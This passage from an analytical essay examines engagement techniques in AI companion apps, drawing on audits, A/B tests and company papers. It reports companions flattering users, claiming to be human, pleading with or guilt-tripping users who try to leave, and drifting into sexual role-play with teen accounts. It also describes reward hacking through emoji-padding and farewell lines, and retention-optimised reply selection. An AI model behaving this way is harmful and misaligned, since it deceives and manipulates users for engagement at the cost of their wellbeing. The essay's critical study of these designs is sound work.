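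Schüll's gamblers went to the machines partly to get away from people, mainly from the demands that people made. They are an odd model for users of an app that simulates a person, but a companion that always acts pleased to see the user might offer the same relief. One that sulks or asks for care would not. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) drew on interviews and chat excerpts from 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, and found companions that claimed to need looking after.

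The psychologist Mike Dixon and his colleagues use the term "dark flow" for the absorbed state of slot machine players. *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play* (Dixon, Stange and colleagues, 2017) reports results from 136 regular gamblers recruited at a Canadian casino. Each played 250 spins on two simulated machines. Both machines cost 20 cents a spin and paid back 92.4% of the money on average, but one spread the bet over 20 lines and the other put it all on one. The 20-line machine paid something on 82 spins, compared with 13 on the other. On 49 of those 82 spins, the machine gave celebratory feedback even though the payment was smaller than the bet.

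After each game, players rated statements such as "I lost track of time" and "I forgot everything around me". About 76% preferred the 20-line machine. Dark flow scores correlated with problem gambling scores at 0.57 on the 20-line machine and 0.49 on the one-line machine. Dark flow on the 20-line machine also correlated with symptoms of depression, at 0.51. Dixon and colleagues suggest that absorption gives some depressed people a rest from their thoughts. That is plausible, but the results would look much the same if heavy gambling made people depressed.

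A later experiment, *Contrasting Mind-Wandering, (Dark) Flow, and Affect*, found much weaker correlations, of about 0.2, between flow and problem gambling. Flow was also only slightly higher on the multiline machine, at 1.42 compared with 1.32. The most useful finding for companions is therefore probably that people can become deeply absorbed in something that involves no skill.

### What could be difficult about a conversation

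The candidates for difficulty in a conversation are effort, disagreement and intimacy that the user has to earn.

Effort is the easiest part of difficulty to measure. Writing a long message is harder than writing a short one, and thinking of something to say is harder than tapping a suggestion. The review *Artificial intelligence dependency in college students* proposes that low friction and rapid reward may make people more likely to rely on AI repeatedly. An operator could reduce effort for users whose messages are getting shorter. But effort is only part of what makes a game difficult, since tasks that aren't games, such as filling in a tax form, also take effort.

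Disagreement is a closer match to difficulty in a game, because a user can fail to persuade a character or have to rethink an opinion. Many companions offer little of it. *Human 2.0?* describes interviews in which Replika users called their companions always available and often agreeable. *Fast-Food Intimacy* (2026) quotes the sociologist Anthony Elliott, who sees intimacy with algorithms as largely "the elimination of unpredictability, uncertainty and ambivalence". If he is right, people choose companions because the difficulty has already been removed.

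Intimacy that users must unlock looks the most like a game. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* mentions chatbots that let users unlock new abilities by interacting more often. Usually, though, the user only has to keep chatting. Someone who needs 500 messages to reach the "girlfriend" level can't fail, so the requirement is closer to a quota than a challenge. It would become a challenge if the character judged what the user wrote and could turn them down.

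An operator that wanted longer conversations might do better to offer intimacy than to withhold it. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations continued for more than twice as many messages on average after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, and for over 50% more after the chatbot misrepresented its sentience. These are correlations among unusually heavy users, and people already settling in for a long talk may be more likely to turn romantic. Still, a system that learned only from conversation length could easily learn this pattern.

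### How easing becomes flattery

In a companion, a difficulty-adjustment loop would look for signs such as shorter messages or longer gaps between them, estimate the chance that the user will leave, change the character's behaviour and check again. Most conversations have no score, so the operator can't match challenge to skill, but it can predict churn as easily as in any other app. An operator that adjusts a companion automatically will therefore tend to end up optimising for lower churn, even if nobody prefers that objective.

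Suppose two users each tell a companion that they will quit their job tomorrow, with no savings and no other work. The first is a settled user and the second has been using the companion less. An honest objection raises the chance that the user stops using the companion this week from 1% to 1.5% for the first and from 10% to 15% for the second. A system that minimises churn therefore gains ten times as much by agreeing with the second user, although the two plans are equally bad.

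Making a game easier does little damage compared with making a companion's conversation easier. A player may overestimate their own skill after an easier puzzle, but a user may miss the only objection they were going to hear. The users who are likely to leave may also include those who have started to doubt that the companion is good for them, and the system would adjust the conversation most to please them.

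One of Chen and Hiniker's participants returned more often because her companion agreed with her. A model can flatter users without predicting how likely each one is to leave. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it flattered everyone.

Reducing churn won't always produce flattery, however. Some users get bored of being told they are right, and the loop might learn to argue with them, much as Mi and Gao's system makes a game harder when it seems too easy. Chen and Hiniker describe companions that baited users into arguments. Arguments are hard to walk away from, so they could keep users as well as compliments do.

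For this reason, a tester should check whether a character's honesty changes with the user's risk of leaving, as well as whether it flatters. Two sets of accounts could hold identical conversations, one set every day and the other at growing intervals, and then describe the same bad plan. If the accounts that talked less and less often got approval much more often, and the difference remained when the character had no access to dates, the operator would need to explain why. Rauh and colleagues' audit could not have found this, because one researcher followed the same script in each app.

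### Instant replies, suggestions and missing endings

Some ordinary features of chat apps could support absorption even without difficulty adjustment. Instant replies, for example, provide quick feedback, which is one of the preconditions for flow. They also remove pauses in which a user might look at the clock. Similar pauses during payouts annoyed Schüll's gamblers. A human friend often takes minutes or hours to answer.

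Suggested messages keep a conversation going when the user runs out of things to say. Their effect on flow is harder to predict, because a person who only taps suggestions has less to do and may pay less attention. Suggestions might make a session longer but less absorbing. Researchers could test this by measuring both how long people talk and how well they notice a change elsewhere on the screen.

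Games have stopping points, such as the end of a level or a match, although designers often try to hurry players past them. A conversation with a companion has none unless someone says goodbye, and every reply can end with a question. Chen and Hiniker found that companions coaxed users into continuing. Each time Rauh and colleagues closed a chat in HiWaifu, a pop-up suggested similar characters. Anyone with a phone can test for this by counting the steps it takes to stop and the invitations to continue that appear along the way.

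Commercial pressure can also work against flow. HiWaifu plays a full-screen video advertisement whenever the user opens a chat. The operator has to trade advertising income against the user's uninterrupted attention.

### Does flow need skill?

Someone could object that flow has little to do with companions, because it needs skill and challenge and casual chat has neither.

Melnikoff, Carlson and Stillman (2022), in *A computational theory of the subjective experience of flow*, give the best reason to doubt the objection. They propose that flow depends on how much a person's immediate result tells them about whether they will get what they want. They measure this as mutual information:

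I(M; E) = H(M) − H(M | E)

M is the immediate result, such as hitting a target, E is the final outcome, such as winning a prize, and H measures uncertainty. Suppose a player hits the target half the time. If a hit always wins the prize and a miss never does, I is 1 bit. If a hit wins 90% of the time and a miss wins 10% of the time, I falls to about 0.53 bits. If the prize is equally likely after a hit or a miss, I is zero.

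People in the experiments reported more flow when the value of I was higher, and the balance between skill and challenge did not explain the effect. The result also held for games of chance. Nearly 400 people played Rock, Paper, Scissors (I = 1.58 bits) and a simpler guessing game called Odds vs. Evens (I = 1 bit) against a computer that chose at random. They reported more flow in Rock, Paper, Scissors, although skill could not help them in either game. The two games differ in other ways, but the other experiments controlled for several of these differences.

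Flow can therefore occur without skill, and the slot machine research supports this. But the comparison still doesn't hold for every companion. If a character responds warmly whatever the user writes, and warmth is what the user wants, then the message makes no difference to the outcome and I is zero. The theory therefore predicts little flow with the most agreeable companions. Melnikoff and colleagues also found that the effect disappeared for people who only watched the game, which is another reason to doubt that tapping suggested messages is absorbing.

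A defender of the comparison could reply, as with variable rewards, that the user wants something less certain than warmth. But unless researchers ask users about their goals beforehand, someone could choose a goal afterwards to fit almost any result. *Connecting self-esteem to problematic AI chatbot use* attributes flow with chatbots to curiosity and interest, but this flow may be a different kind of absorption from the one Csikszentmihalyi described.

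Role-play is a much better candidate for flow. A user questioning a suspect in a detective story can fail, and learns from each answer whether the question worked. Paradot offers detailed role-play scenarios in its "dating space". *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that companion-like exchanges sometimes occur within role-play, where they serve the story more than an ongoing relationship. A user can spend three hours absorbed in such a story without being especially attached to the character, so long sessions alone are poor evidence of emotional dependence.

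Language practice meets the classic conditions for flow almost perfectly, and researchers already study flow among people learning English, as in *The Predicative Power of Learner and Teacher Variables on Flow*. The learner has a clear goal, such as ordering a meal in French, and gets feedback from whether the character understands. The app can use simpler words when the learner struggles. Because it can also measure skill, the operator can choose between matching challenge to skill and preventing churn. Suppose a learner improves fastest with three corrections in every ten sentences but is most likely to return the next day with only one. A tutor designed for the first objective would make three corrections and a tutor designed for the second would make one, and the difference would eventually show in test scores.

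## Audits of companion apps on sale

Rauh and colleagues produced the most detailed record of game techniques in companion apps by auditing Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi as they stood in November 2025. They started with the apps listed in *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) and searched the Irish and British Google Play stores for more. From over 130 apps, they chose the five with the most users among those that focus on simulated relationships and let users customise the character. Character.AI and Talkie are not among the five.

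One researcher followed a script in each app over three rounds while recording the screen. The first round covered signing up and creating a character, and the second covered everything the researcher could reach without paying. In the third, the researcher bought in-app currency and a subscription, tried the paid features and went through the cancellation steps. The researcher also left each app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours, noted any notifications, and then sent another message. The whole team annotated the first round, and two people independently annotated each app in the later rounds.

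### What the annotators counted

The annotators marked 276 dark patterns. Information-flow patterns hide, delay or misstate something the user needs to know, for example by claiming that a character has "infinite" memory. Choice-architecture patterns skew the user's options, as when a large "subscribe" button sits next to a small X. The last column covers anything else an annotator considered a dark pattern.

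| App | Information flow | Choice architecture | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 13 | 63 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 25 | 59 |
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 18 | 53 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 20 | 51 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 13 | 50 |
| All five | 87 | 100 | 89 | 276 |

These totals are a poor measure of how gamified an app is. Nomi has no games, levels or shop, yet it has only one dark pattern fewer than Paradot, which has levels, daily rewards and a shop. Many of the dark patterns counted involve selling subscriptions. Fifteen were on subscription pages, and another 20 were in advertisements for subscriptions inside the apps. The count also gives a small close button the same weight as a gambling game, and an app with more screens has more places where dark patterns can be found.

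Rauh and colleagues compared their findings with Google Play reviews. For each app and each type of problem, they retrieved the 20 reviews closest to a description of the problem and counted how many were about it. On average, about six of the 20 were about dark patterns of either main type, compared with about 14 for bugs and poor performance. Users may mind crashes more, or they may miss dark patterns, which work best when users don't notice them.

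### Game features in the five apps

Replika, Linky and Paradot all have relationship levels and give a daily reward of in-app currency. A blank in the table means the audit doesn't report the feature.

| Feature | Replika | Linky | Paradot | HiWaifu | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship levels | Yes | Yes | Yes | | |
| Daily reward | Yes | Yes | Yes | | |
| Currency for turning on notifications | | Yes | Yes | | |
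| Currency for trying features | | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Currency for inviting friends | | | Yes | Yes | |
| Leaderboard of users | | Yes | | | |
| Chance card draws | | Yes | | | |
| Prompts to return | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some actions move the user towards the next relationship level, which can unlock more "intimacy" with the character. The walk-throughs were too short to reach the higher levels, so they can't show whether each level takes more work than the last, as it does in many games.

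Linky is the most game-like of the five. It puts its daily coin reward on the subscription screen, so users who collect it will probably see the prices too. Users can spend in-app currency on random draws for cards that vary in rarity, and the app's game centre includes slot-machine games. Rauh and colleagues don't give the odds or the price of a draw, or say whether a rare card is guaranteed after a run of failed draws. Without those figures, nobody can calculate what a rare card costs on average or how much a heavy user might lose.

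### Features across the wider market

Five popular apps may not resemble the hundreds of others. *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem* (Brigham, Qin and Kohno, 2026) identified 489 companion apps on the Apple and Google stores. In December 2025, one researcher walked through 30 of them. They were the ten most reviewed apps, ten drawn at random from the rest of the top tenth, and ten drawn from the apps below that. The researcher sent each companion the same nine scripted messages and bought no subscriptions.

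Twelve of the 30 apps (40%) had levels, either for the relationship or for the user's standing in the app. Seven of the ten most reviewed apps had them, compared with five of the other 20. Levels may help apps grow, or successful companies may be better able to afford to build them. A survey at one moment can't show which. Because the sample favours popular apps, the share in the whole market is probably lower than 40%. Weighting each group by its size gives about 30%, but that figure depends heavily on the ten least popular apps and could be far off.

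Six apps gave users currency for watching advertisements, and three gave it for time spent in the app. Anna AI Sweetheart, for example, gave one "gem" for every five minutes. Rewarding time directly may be rare because the operator also has to pay for the replies. Some apps rewarded users for personal information instead. Linky gave currency to users who uploaded photos or supplied their height, weight and occupation.

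Brigham and colleagues found leaderboards in Talkie but do not mention card draws. This is weak evidence that Talkie has none, because they also do not mention the card draws in Linky, which they examined a month after the Trinity team did. Researchers who walk through many apps quickly can miss a feature a few screens deep.

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, also has companions with game features. The best known is Ani, an anime-style girlfriend. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) reports on tests of Grok run between November 2025 and January 2026, using accounts for users aged 13 to 17. Talking to a companion and doing things it "likes" raised the relationship level, and keeping up a "streak" unlocked clothing for the companion. Push notifications invited users to continue conversations, including sexual scenarios.

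There is much less evidence for the numerical affection score often attributed to Ani than for the relationship levels, which testers saw in the app. Analytics Insight's *How to Talk with Ani Using Grok Companion Mode* gives the score a range of −10 to +15, with up to six points for a friendly or inquisitive message, but it is an undated user guide.

### Prompts to return and replies to leaving

All five apps in the Trinity audit, including the two without daily rewards, encourage regular visits by sending notifications or having the character express worry after an absence. Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them sexually suggestive, and users had to find at least four settings on two screens to turn them off. Replika has a "diary" of what the character supposedly did and thought while the user was away, so the user has something new to read on returning.

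The researcher also told each character that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character replied, "Wait, please don't go!" and said it would miss the user deeply. Replika's asked why the user wanted to cancel their chats, and Linky's asked, "Why would you do that?" HiWaifu's reply was slightly guilt-inducing but ended with the character walking away. Paradot's character sent only a picture of itself with a blank expression.

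These are single replies, so they show that an ordinary user can get such an answer, but not how often. Rauh and colleagues note that the replies fit earlier work by Julian De Freitas and colleagues on companions' farewells. Announcing plans to delete an app is also more dramatic than saying goodnight.

Text in the interface is better evidence of design than a model's replies. Someone at the company presumably wrote or approved it, whereas a model's pleading reply may be unplanned. In two of the 30 apps that Brigham and colleagues examined, closing a chat opened a dialogue box, written as if by the companion, that pleaded with the user and suggested that leaving would be "cruel". When the researcher went to delete a Replika account, the app showed the character with crossed arms and the words "Is this the end?"

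### Marketing or manipulation

The Trinity annotators disagreed about 11 of the 89 patterns in the "other" column, or 12%, twice the average rate across the audit. The disputed items included some in-app advertisements, currency given for inviting friends, features that unlocked only at a certain level, and a character that thanked the user for a purchase. The annotators also disagreed about whether the lack of a warning about Linky's card draws was a dark pattern in its own right.

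More careful annotation probably wouldn't settle these disputes, which are about whether a design works against the user's interest. A recording shows that Paradot gives currency for inviting friends, and it's easy to see how that benefits Paradot. Whether it harms anyone depends on what users do next, such as whether they pester their friends and regret it. Two annotators who agree about everything on the screen could still guess differently about that.

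The low overall rate of disagreement is also weaker support than it looks. Annotators worked in pairs to miss fewer patterns, and each pair compared notes before the team counted disagreements, so the rate doesn't measure how often two people working alone would mark the same thing. The count of 276 is best read as the number of design choices that trained observers found objectionable, including some marginal cases.

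Intent is harder still to establish. The team's definition leaves it out, but the AI Accountability Lab's *AI Companions* (2026), a policy brief from the same group, argues that using design elements known to be manipulative is "a sufficient indicator of the designer's intent". This goes too far, because a small studio might add a daily reward simply because almost every mobile game has one, without considering whom it might harm. A regulator can still object to the feature, but would need internal documents or testimony to show what the company intended.

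Leaks sometimes provide part of the evidence about a developer's intent. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that Grok's website revealed the instructions behind several characters, including Ani. The instructions for a conspiracy theorist character included the line "Keep the human engaged by asking follow up questions when appropriate." An outside tester could have counted the follow-up questions but could not have known that xAI had told the character to ask them. The line is still ambiguous, because people also ask follow-up questions to be polite.

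### Asking a companion whether it is human

In November 2026, Andelka Phillips, a law scholar at the University of Leicester, asked companions on several services whether they were human. Phillips reports in *The Ticker Tape* that two characters on Character.AI said they were, as did characters on Nomi and Kindroid. On Nastia, one character claimed to be "fully flesh and blood", while another said it was "not quite human". Pi answered plainly that it was an AI.

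Some of these false answers are more worrying than others. One of the Character.AI characters was Oscar Wilde, and users who choose to talk to him presumably know that he is dead. The Kindroid character said it had travelled through time. But the Nastia character's answer contained nothing fantastical that would show it was false. When Phillips asked the Nomi character whether anyone on the platform was an AI, it said it couldn't tell whether it was "truly an AI" or a program imitating human behaviour.

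Seven conversations show that some companions on sale will claim to be human, but they are too few to estimate how many do. Brigham and colleagues included "Are you human?" in their script for all 30 apps, which could have given a much better estimate, but they do not report a count of the answers. They did find that 14 apps displayed a written disclaimer during the walk-through, usually at the top of the chat, where new messages pushed it out of view. Only two kept it visible throughout.

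A tester should question several characters in each app, since the two on Nastia disagreed, and repeat the question from fresh accounts. Ten honest answers would be weak evidence, because a character that answered falsely a quarter of the time would still give ten honest answers in a row about 6% of the time. After 100 honest answers in a row, a false-answer rate above about 3% would be unlikely. The tester should also ask both during a role-play and after explicitly ending it. Users want a character to stay in its role during a story, but if it still claims to be human after they have dropped the story, they are being deceived. This distinction matters for disclosure duties such as the one in the EU's AI Act.

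Linky makes it harder for users to tell whether a message comes from a person or an AI character, because both can message them and the notifications do not clearly distinguish the two. CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’* (2026) describes more than 20 versions of a dating app, run by one studio in China for American users, in which three in four profiles were AI. Those users had signed up to meet people, so they had less reason than companion app users to ask whether a profile was AI.

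### Behaviour that appears later

The Trinity audit and the survey of 30 apps describe what a new user encounters, since neither followed an account for months. A companion may behave differently once it has a long history with someone.

A companion's behavior can change during a single long conversation. Common Sense Media tested Good Rudi, a red panda that was the only companion Grok offered to users who gave an age under 18. In extended conversations, it began replying in the voices of the adult companions and allowed sexual role-play with teenage accounts. Testing with a nine-message script would probably not have revealed this. Common Sense Media also concludes that Grok's levels and streaks create dependency, but an audit can't establish that.

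Researchers can automate longer tests. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) describes a method in which simulated users with different personas talk to Replika about high-risk subjects over many turns, and a language model then labels the replies. This allows far more conversations than a researcher could conduct manually. The method can show how a companion treats a vulnerable person, but not how the conversations affect that person, because a simulated user doesn't become attached, lose sleep or stop seeing friends.

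To find that out, *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* recommends following users over time through surveys, interviews, donated chat records, experiments and aggregated data from AI companies. The companies are in the best position to start because they already log when each user comes back.

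## Companies' experiments on their own users

Companies that log when people come back can also run A/B tests on them. The most detailed published example comes from a puzzle game. *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games* (Ascarza, Netzer and Runge, 2025) analyses a trial in which the game's maker gave easier puzzles to some of about 330,000 players who had been playing very little.

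### Easier puzzles for players who might leave

The game resembles *Candy Crush Saga*. Players match coloured pieces to pass levels, and lose one of five lives each time they fail. A lost life takes 30 minutes to come back. From level 40, every twentieth level ends at a "gate", where players must wait five days or pay about $1 in coins. Players start with a free supply of coins and buy more with real money when it runs out. Coins also buy new lives and "extras" that make a level easier.

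Players qualified for the trial if they had passed level 20 and then played fewer than 20 rounds in a week. The company randomly put about 42% of them in the treatment group and left the rest with normal boards. Every midnight it set each treated player's difficulty for the next day based on how many rounds they had played in the past seven days. Matching colours were 20% more likely to appear together for players just under 20 rounds, and 100% more likely for those with five or fewer. Treated players who reached 20 rounds went back to normal boards.

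The first day gives the cleanest comparison, because after that the difficulty a player faced depended partly on how much they had played since the trial began.

| First-day result | Normal boards | Easier boards |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds won | 36.8% | 50.9% |
| Rounds played per player | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| New levels passed per player | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Rounds with a real-money purchase, per 1,000 players | 5.7 | 6.9 |
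| Players who returned the next day | 29.5% | 32.2% |

Easier boards raised the share of rounds won by 14.1 percentage points. They also raised the share of players who returned the next day from about 29.5% to 32.2%, an increase of 2.7 points, give or take about 0.3. Over 30 days, players given easier boards played on about one more day than the others and played ten more rounds.

The company had expected easier boards to cost it money, because players who are winning don't need to buy help. In any single round, treated players were less likely to spend coins on an extra (0.39% compared with 0.45%). But they played more rounds, and their total spending was higher on the first day and throughout the following month. Ascarza and colleagues estimated the extra revenue at seven or eight cents per player over 30 days, about four-fifths from purchases and the rest from advertising. The estimate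 is rough because they had to use industry averages for advertising prices.

Ascarza and colleagues think players become more willing to pay at a gate when they are making progress. Among players at a gate, the chance of using coins to pass it rose from 0.55% to 0.63% per round. This increase is weaker evidence than the rise in total spending, because the easier boards also changed which players reached a gate. People who had bought something before level 20 produced more than twice as much extra revenue as the average player.

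This system changed what real people did, whereas the designers of engagement-optimised matchmaking tested it mainly in simulation. But the trial measured only play and spending. A player who drops below 20 rounds a week may be bored or may have decided to cut down, and their return counts as a success in either case. Ascarza and colleagues also leave open whether easier boards stop people from improving, which would make the game more frustrating once normal difficulty returned.

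The rule also rewards absence, as an "I missed you" message does. Players who noticed it could get easier boards by taking a few days off, but the company made the changes out of players' view. A companion app could also use absence as a trigger, but it would have to change something other than a board.

### Choosing the reply that keeps people talking

Chai Research, which runs the companion app Chai, published a method for making chatbot conversations more engaging (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*). The company tested it on a chatbot that is very weak by current standards, so the size of the results may not carry over to newer models, but the method works with any model.

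It starts by labelling old replies according to what the user did next. In a conversation with L replies from the chatbot, reply number i gets the label

yᵢ = 1 if i ≤ L − K, and yᵢ = 0 otherwise

K is the number of replies at the end of a conversation that count as failures. Chai got its best results with K = 2, so a conversation with ten replies produced eight labels of 1 and two of 0. The company didn't need to ask users anything or pay anyone to read the replies to get these labels.

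A second, smaller language model then learns to predict the label from the reply and the conversation before it. This is the reward model:

R(rᵢ) = P(yᵢ = 1 | rᵢ, conversation so far)

When a user sends a message, the chatbot writes N different replies, and the app sends the one with the highest score:

reply sent = argmax R(r), for r in {r¹, r², …, rᴺ}

Chai usually generated four replies and showed the user only the highest-scoring one. If the replies scored 0.71, 0.64, 0.83 and 0.59, the user would see the third.

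The label counts every ending as a failure, so a user who says goodnight after a good conversation produces the same two zeros as one who gives up in disgust. A reward model trained on such labels could easily learn to score "you should get some sleep" lower than a reply that ends with a question. Irvine and colleagues didn't test how their system handled goodbyes, but an operator could discourage goodbyes this way without anyone deciding to.

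Irvine and colleagues reported that the method made conversations up to 70% longer in one test and raised retention by more than 30% in another. The retention result comes from a 30-day experiment that compared three reward models with no reward model. The first predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, the second whether the user would accept the reply without pressing the regenerate button, and the third whether both would happen.

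| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the gap between the first two rows is probably not due to chance. One possible reason for the gap is that people also continue a conversation when a reply is confusing or wrong, to ask what the character meant, and might then be less inclined to come back.

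These are relative changes, and Irvine and colleagues don't give the app's actual retention. If 500 out of 10,000 new users would normally still be active on day 30, a 30.3% increase would raise that to about 650. In relative terms, the puzzle game's 2.7 points would be an increase of about 9%.

Chai also trained reward models on the star ratings that users gave to individual replies. A model that predicted whether a reply would get at least three stars out of four made conversations 9.8% longer, but one that predicted the full four stars had no clear effect. Users gave four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, so the top rating contained little information. The ratings were the closest Chai came to asking users what they thought of a reply, but they were much less useful for prolonging conversations than data on whether users kept typing.

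Chai also ran two smaller tests that are relevant to other chat apps. Delaying each reply by one second shortened conversations by 3%, and delaying it by two seconds shortened them by 6%. This supports the idea that instant replies help hold people's attention, but users may simply get through fewer messages when each one takes longer. Choosing each reply from 16 candidates instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 14% but quadrupled the cost of generating replies, and Chai stayed with four.

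### What Chai and Meta disclosed later

According to Chai's *Strategic Round II* page, the company also put the best-of-four system into its app in March 2023 and saw a "huge boost" in day-30 retention.

*Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports Chai's 30-day test of a system that picked one of three small models at random to write each reply. Its users came back more often and spent more time in the app than those who talked to OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5. Lu and colleagues credit the variety that comes from mixing models with different strengths. Variable rewards might instead explain the result, with the unpredictability of the replies bringing users back. Chai could test this by having the same three models take turns in a fixed order. If that worked as well as random selection, unpredictability would not be the reason.

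Lu and colleagues acknowledge that retention "may not perfectly align with the metrics that are of true interest". To get closer to those metrics, they also measure the average time each visitor spends in the app.

Chai has since moved from choosing among finished replies to training the chatbot itself on users' preferences. In a June 2025 press release, Chai listed several such methods and said they improved day-30 retention. On its *Applied Research* page, the company says monetisation and engagement rise only when it makes the AI better. That claim is hard to assess if the company also uses engagement to decide which AI is better. In a July press release, Chai (2026) reported annual recurring revenue of $100 million. Its founder, William Beauchamp, also called the latest version of the app the safest yet, while Apple was reviewing it for the App Store.

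Meta has published more detail than Chai about recent systems. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tested each of the last eight on real users for a week, typically giving the new version to 10% of traffic and comparing the results with another 10%. It measured "breadth", or how regularly people used the characters during the week, and "depth", or how much people used them if they used them at all.

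Seven of the eight versions improved both measures, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth. Because breadth rose too, the increase in depth is unlikely to come from light users leaving, which could also raise the averages in the first section. A week is too short to show whether people stay for months or tire of the characters.

Version 12 failed in its live test, although before release Meta's reward model had rated it above its predecessor 70.7% of the time on conversations from real users. In the live test, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Training had raised the reward model's scores through changes that did nothing for users, such as adding a great many emojis to replies. Meta now treats a preference rate above 65% as a warning sign.

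Nie and colleagues also tried predicting whether a user would reply within ten minutes, much as Chai had, and whether a user would give a thumbs-up. They decided against training the chatbot directly on these predictions, partly because people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when compliments and good wishes are common, so a model trained on those ratings learns to flatter. Meta used the predictions only to help select training examples.

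*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how another Meta team trained a model on heart reactions from Meta AI, the company's general assistant, where users put a heart on about one message in a thousand. The version trained most strongly to get hearts received 28% more of them, or about 28 more per 100,000 messages at that rate. Its tone became more bubbly, and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When the team pushed too hard for hearts, the model kept adding closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often leave a heart as they finish a conversation.

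Chai's method would have scored those goodbyes low because they come at the end of a conversation. Both companies wanted engaged users, but they measured different things, so one company's training rewarded goodbyes and the other's penalized them. A regulator who wants to know why a companion resists farewells should therefore ask what training signal the operator used.

Operators can also change what a companion does without retraining it. *PaRT* (2025) reports a week-long test of a social chatbot that introduced its own topics. Conversations lasted 362 seconds on average, compared with 297 for a version that waited for the user. A forum post, *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, argues that if a company tries many changes, even random ones, and keeps only those that improve retention, the product will drift towards whatever brings people back, through a process like natural selection.

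### The GPT-4o update that users liked

Meta's live test revealed the fault in version 12 because people used it less. Such tests are much worse at revealing faults that people enjoy. OpenAI learned this in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, more flattering to users.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, one of which added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. Before release, the automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process and released the update on the basis of the favourable results.

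OpenAI's update reached all users on 25 April. The model flattered users, but it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The company later wrote that releasing the update had been "the wrong call".

The A/B test could hardly have prevented this, because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and training had already rewarded the model for good ratings. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both training and the test. A larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident that people liked the update.

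It's less clear how much the ratings caused the problem. OpenAI thinks they probably amplified it, but that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. This was an early assessment by the company responsible. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when the A/B results are good.

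The lesson from ChatGPT, a general assistant, applies at least as strongly to companions, whose users come for warmth and may be less likely to object to too much of it. None of the tests described so far measured whether people were better off, and adding such a measure would be fairly cheap. A month later, a company could ask a random sample from each group whether they were glad of the time they had spent. With 2,000 answers from each group, a difference of about three percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance. The company would have to include people who had stopped using the app, since those who stayed are more likely to approve of it. It should also ask about sleep and time with friends, because people can be glad of flattery that doesn't make them better off.

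### Long conversations and return visits

Chai's experiment showed that a change can lengthen conversations a lot but improve retention much less. Older records from Microsoft appear to show an even sharper conflict between how long users talk and how often they return. Zo, a chatbot with the persona of a 21-year-old woman, talked to more than a million people between 2016 and 2019. In *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor*, Brinkman and Grudin (2024) analysed the complete logs of 2,000 of these users. The tenth with the longest average sessions had fewer sessions than average, and the tenth with the most sessions had shorter sessions than average.

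Brinkman and Grudin stress that this is only a correlation, and part of it may come from how the average is calculated. Someone who talks to Zo once, for 60 exchanges, has an average session of 60. If they come back for nine chats of ten exchanges each, their average drops to 15. People who visit only once or twice can therefore reach the top tenth with a single long conversation, while regular visitors would need a long conversation nearly every time.

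Comparing types of users avoids most of this problem. Brinkman and Grudin had judges read each user's logs and decide what the person wanted from Zo.

| What the user wanted | Average number of sessions | Exchanges per session |
|---|---|---|
| Friendship | 12.2 | 22.8 |
| A girlfriend | 10.2 | 40.4 |
| To test the chatbot | 3.4 | 21.1 |
| Games and other set activities | 3.3 | 7.5 |

People looking for friendship had sessions about as long as those of people testing the chatbot, but more than three times as many. Microsoft could not have told from session length alone which users were coming back. Users who treated Zo as a girlfriend had both long sessions and many of them. However, the judges saw the whole record before they chose a label, so they may have been more likely to see friendship in someone who kept returning.

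Zo also remembered almost nothing between conversations. Brinkman and Grudin note that people who had poured out their hearts found the next day that it had forgotten everything. That could explain why some long conversations led to nothing further, but the explanation would apply much less to a current companion with a long memory.

Microsoft's designers had expected games to bring people back to Zo, but the users who came mainly for games and similar activities had the fewest sessions. In the companion game Bside, by contrast, Zhu reports that nearly 30% of those who went on an adventure with their character were back seven days later, and that adventures beat chat in all 24 daily groups compared. That consistency makes luck an unlikely explanation, but Zhu's caveat about invested players still applies.

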